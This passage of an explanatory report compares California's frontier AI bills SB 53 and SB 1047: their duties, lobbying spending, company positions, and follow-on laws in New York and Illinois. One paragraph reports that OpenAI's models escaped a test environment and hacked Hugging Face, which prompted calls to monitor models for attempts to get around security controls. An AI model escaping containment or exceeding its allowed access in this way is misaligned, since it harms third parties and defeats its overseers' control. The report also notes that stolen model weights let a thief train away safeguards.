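The law does, however, protect employees in safety roles who speak up before harm occurs, contrary to the Public Press's conclusion. They are covered if they reasonably believe that their company's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's disclosure rules. Neither ground requires anyone to have been hurt. Rosenberg's narrower objection is stronger, because an employee who relies on the first ground has to judge that a problem could lead to a catastrophe as the act defines it, which is hard to know in advance.

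Gandhi defended the narrower protection as a balance between public safety and trade secrets. He feared that if it covered too many people, some would use it unfairly. Wiener said the law was groundbreaking because it protected people who report unsafe practices that are not illegal. The Public Press found that federal aviation, rail and motor vehicle laws already protected such people, including contractors.

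The change to incident reporting is harder to defend. Under the final text, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt, when a warning may come too late. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that a thief can train away the model's safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter of the bill, called such a theft a "huge red flag" for the authorities. Woodside still valued the law because it would generate evidence for later regulation.

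### How positions moved after the law passed

OpenAI soon promoted California's law as a model. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political committee partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the act into line with SB 53. Hochul then proposed replacing the act's whole text with language taken almost word for word from California's law, according to reporting by City & State New York that the Public Press cited. The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some of its stronger provisions, and Hochul signed the result in December 2025.

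Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism". Because Congress had not passed a national law, OpenAI would encourage large states to copy one another until their rules amounted to a national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, told Politico that the company had tried to weaken both the California and New York laws.

In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which combined the other two states' rules with mandatory third-party audits. Calvin had expected the company to lobby for a version without audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI had endorsed a requirement that California removed from SB 53 less than a year earlier, although there is no public record of what the company said about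 audits then.

Its support for state regulation had limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane called independent audits an essential part of a national standard, but warned states against adding much more or taking on technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending money to override state AI laws. Stan (2026) drew this contrast in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

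In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request came after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get around security controls and leak other organisations' confidential data. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Kim (2026), writing for the Korean news site inews24, linked the change of position to the hack, but OpenAI had already endorsed Illinois's audits three months earlier.

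## How the lobbying compares with the fight over SB 1047 in 2024

SB 53 met far less public opposition than SB 1047, Senator Wiener's earlier bill on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. More than 150 companies, groups and individuals opposed SB 1047. They included OpenAI, Google and Meta, none of which publicly opposed SB 53. Google's lobbying total fell steeply from 2024 to 2025 while Meta's rose, but neither change is good evidence of how hard the company fought Wiener's bills.

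### What SB 1047 would have required

To be covered by SB 1047, a model had to meet the same computing threshold as in SB 53 and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill also covered some models that other companies made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if they spent more than $10 million on computing. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the California Legislature's final text, would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose how they try to do so.

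Before training a model, a developer would have had to follow SB 1047's requirements to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt.

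Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued for damages as well as penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million.

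Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors. A company that published a weak protocol and followed it would have complied with SB 53 but might still have lost a case under SB 1047.

The Senate passed SB 1047 32–1 in May 2024. In August, Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A letter from Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders had warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains that the perjury provision applied to developers who lied about a model's design or testing. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on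 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day.

### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

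SB 53 does little to meet the first two objections. Like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power and applies regardless of how they are used, though it adds a revenue threshold for most duties. Newsom signed it anyway, so his objection to SB 1047's thresholds was probably not decisive. SB 53's lighter duties and the quieter opposition better explain why he signed it. Transformer wrote that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure" when he vetoed SB 1047. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, but many of them dealt with narrower problems, such as deepfakes.

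On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it harder to dismiss the group as acting for the bill's supporters.

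The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June, after public comments (Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025)). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes its approach as "trust but verify".

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January, before the working group's draft report appeared, but the group shaped the bill's text. In July, the Assembly's privacy committee described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and added more of them, including the audits that legislators later removed. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of Governor Newsom (2025) said it built on the report he had commissioned.

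### What companies reported spending in 2024

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying California's government from July to September 2024, more than any other lobbyist employer and nearly 90 times what it had spent in the same quarter of 2023. CalMatters reported that Amazon spent more than $918,000, its most in any quarter on record, and Meta nearly $366,000. SB 1047's final votes and veto came in the same quarter, so Google's total could easily be mistaken for the amount it spent fighting the bill.

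Most of the money went toward fighting two other bills, which would have made large technology platforms pay to support journalism. Google paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, and both groups ran television and social media advertisements against the bills. Senator Steve Glazer estimated that his bill would have raised $500 million a year. Both bills died after Google agreed to a deal that included $55 million over five years for local newsrooms.

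That leaves about $950,000 for Google's other lobbying that quarter, which covered more than 30 bills, including SB 1047, and extended to the governor's office and several state agencies. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's effort against his bill in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place more online and on social media. As the bill's author, he was well placed to notice heavy lobbying of legislators and had little reason to play it down.

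Google's lobbying apart from payments to associations probably increased in 2025, even though its total spending fell by about two-thirds, from about $11.2 million in the first nine months of 2024 to a little over $3.5 million in all of 2025. Without the payments to the two associations, the 2024 figure is only about $1.5 million. Even if Google spent another $1.3 million from October to December, matching its quarterly record before that summer, the total would be $2.8 million. The 2025 total may include payments to associations too, however.

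CCIA's reports are misleading in the same way. It spent nearly $7.4 million in 2024, according to CalMatters (2025), but only $60,000 in the first half of 2025. CalMatters found that Google's money made CCIA's summer 2024 budget hundreds of times larger than its spring budget, which implies that CCIA spent at most about $35,000 that spring. It was spending at roughly that rate again in early 2025. Adding CCIA's 2024 total to Google's would also count Google's $7 million twice.

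Meta's figures, by contrast, exaggerate how hard it fought SB 53 compared with SB 1047. It spent at least $4.6 million in 2025, which averages $1.15 million a quarter, about three times what it spent in the quarter when SB 1047 passed. But Meta publicly opposed SB 1047 and not SB 53, and the chatbot bill AB 1064 very likely explains part of the rise.

Meta's 2024 spending also covered issues other than AI safety. The company had threatened to remove news posts if the journalism bills passed, and it lobbied on a bill to fine social media companies for harming children (Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*).

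OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED. Its lobbying that year covered more than SB 1047, since KQED also names the company among the opponents of a bill on discrimination by AI systems.

Anthropic first reported lobbying spending in California in 2025, so it appears to have reported none for 2024. It still clearly influenced SB 1047. In July 2024 it sent legislators a list of amendments that would win its support. One was to drop the Frontier Model Division from the bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, and Wiener did so in August. Sending such a letter does not necessarily trigger a lobbying report.

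Google also gave a total of $107,500 in campaign contributions to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September 2024. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, and Newsom, who had not yet decided whether to sign it, received none of the money.

### The two fights compared

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
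| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats |
| Registered opponents | More than 150, including individuals | Nine |
| Anthropic | Qualified approval | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European frameworks |
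| Google | Opposed | No public position |
| Meta | Opposed | Qualified approval after the final vote |
| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Outcome | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 | Signed on 29 September 2025 |

A Senate analysis cited by Pluribus News listed more than three opponents of SB 1047 for every supporter. The official list for SB 53 had about six supporters for every opponent. The 2024 count partly reflects how well opponents organised. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed SB 1047, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies against the bill.

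Legislators passed both bills comfortably, with almost identical final votes in the Senate. The main difference was that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 1047's opponents had worked to influence his decision. Several Democratic members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it.

The companies had different reasons for opposing SB 1047. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be held responsible for what other people did with those models. This concern was reasonable because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

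OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it had the expertise to judge threats such as biological weapons. OpenAI thought states should keep to matters like deepfakes and bias in hiring. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom no longer asked California to leave frontier AI alone.

Anthropic's support grew between the two bills. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* counts this as support, which overstates it a little. The letter listed remaining concerns, including the audit rules, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that Anthropic considered too broad.

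The final version of SB 53 had no audits, a longer reporting deadline and narrower whistleblower protections, so Anthropic's endorsement may reflect changes in the legislation more than a change of mind. But in its 2024 letter, Anthropic had also called it essential to give companies incentives to make their safety plans effective. It warned that with transparency alone, a company could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, which can punish a company for breaking its own plan but does little about a weak one.

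### Why the 2025 fight was calmer

The best explanation for the difference is that SB 53 was a narrower bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored both bills, told The Markup in 2024 that technology companies were worried about SB 1047's liability provisions because "liability is alien to tech". SB 53 had no comparable provisions. Startups had been among the loudest opponents of SB 1047, but SB 53's revenue threshold gave most of them little reason to fight it. SB 1047 would not have covered most startups directly either, but many feared losing access to the open models they built their products on.

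Wiener had also learned from the first attempt. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic blamed some of the opposition to SB 1047 on the bill's supporters, who it thought had waited until very late to remove unnecessary burdens. SB 53 had only six registered opponents in July 2025, before the amendments that weakened it most. Those amendments therefore can't explain why the fight was calmer from the start, though they may have helped keep it calm.

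The working group's support probably mattered more to Newsom than to the companies. He had asked for an evidence-based approach, and the group he chose provided one. Its report also made it harder for opponents to dismiss the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies", as Chamber of Progress had described SB 1047. But the report also favoured outside assessments of AI developers, so it gave the industry no obvious reason to relax.

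Companies' voluntary commitments are a weaker explanation, because most were already in place in 2024. Anthropic pointed out in its letter that it, Google and OpenAI had adopted safety frameworks similar to those SB 1047 would require. The largest developers had also made commitments to the White House and at international summits, yet Google and OpenAI still opposed SB 1047. The commitments help as an explanation mainly in combination with the narrower bill, since SB 53 turned existing practices into legal duties, while SB 1047 would have gone well beyond them.

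Competition from other bills probably explains little of the difference in lobbying between SB 1047 and SB 53. Other legislation may have drawn lobbyists away from SB 53 in 2025, when California legislators also considered bills on chatbots, data centres and algorithmic pricing, according to CalMatters. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills across the country that year, only about a dozen of them on AI safety. But SB 1047 attracted intense opposition in 2024 even though nearly 100 companies also opposed the discrimination bill and Google was fighting the journalism bills.

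In June 2025, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. A company that expected the ban to override SB 53 would have had less reason to fight the bill in Sacramento. Relying on a ban would have been risky, though, because none had passed when Newsom signed the bill.
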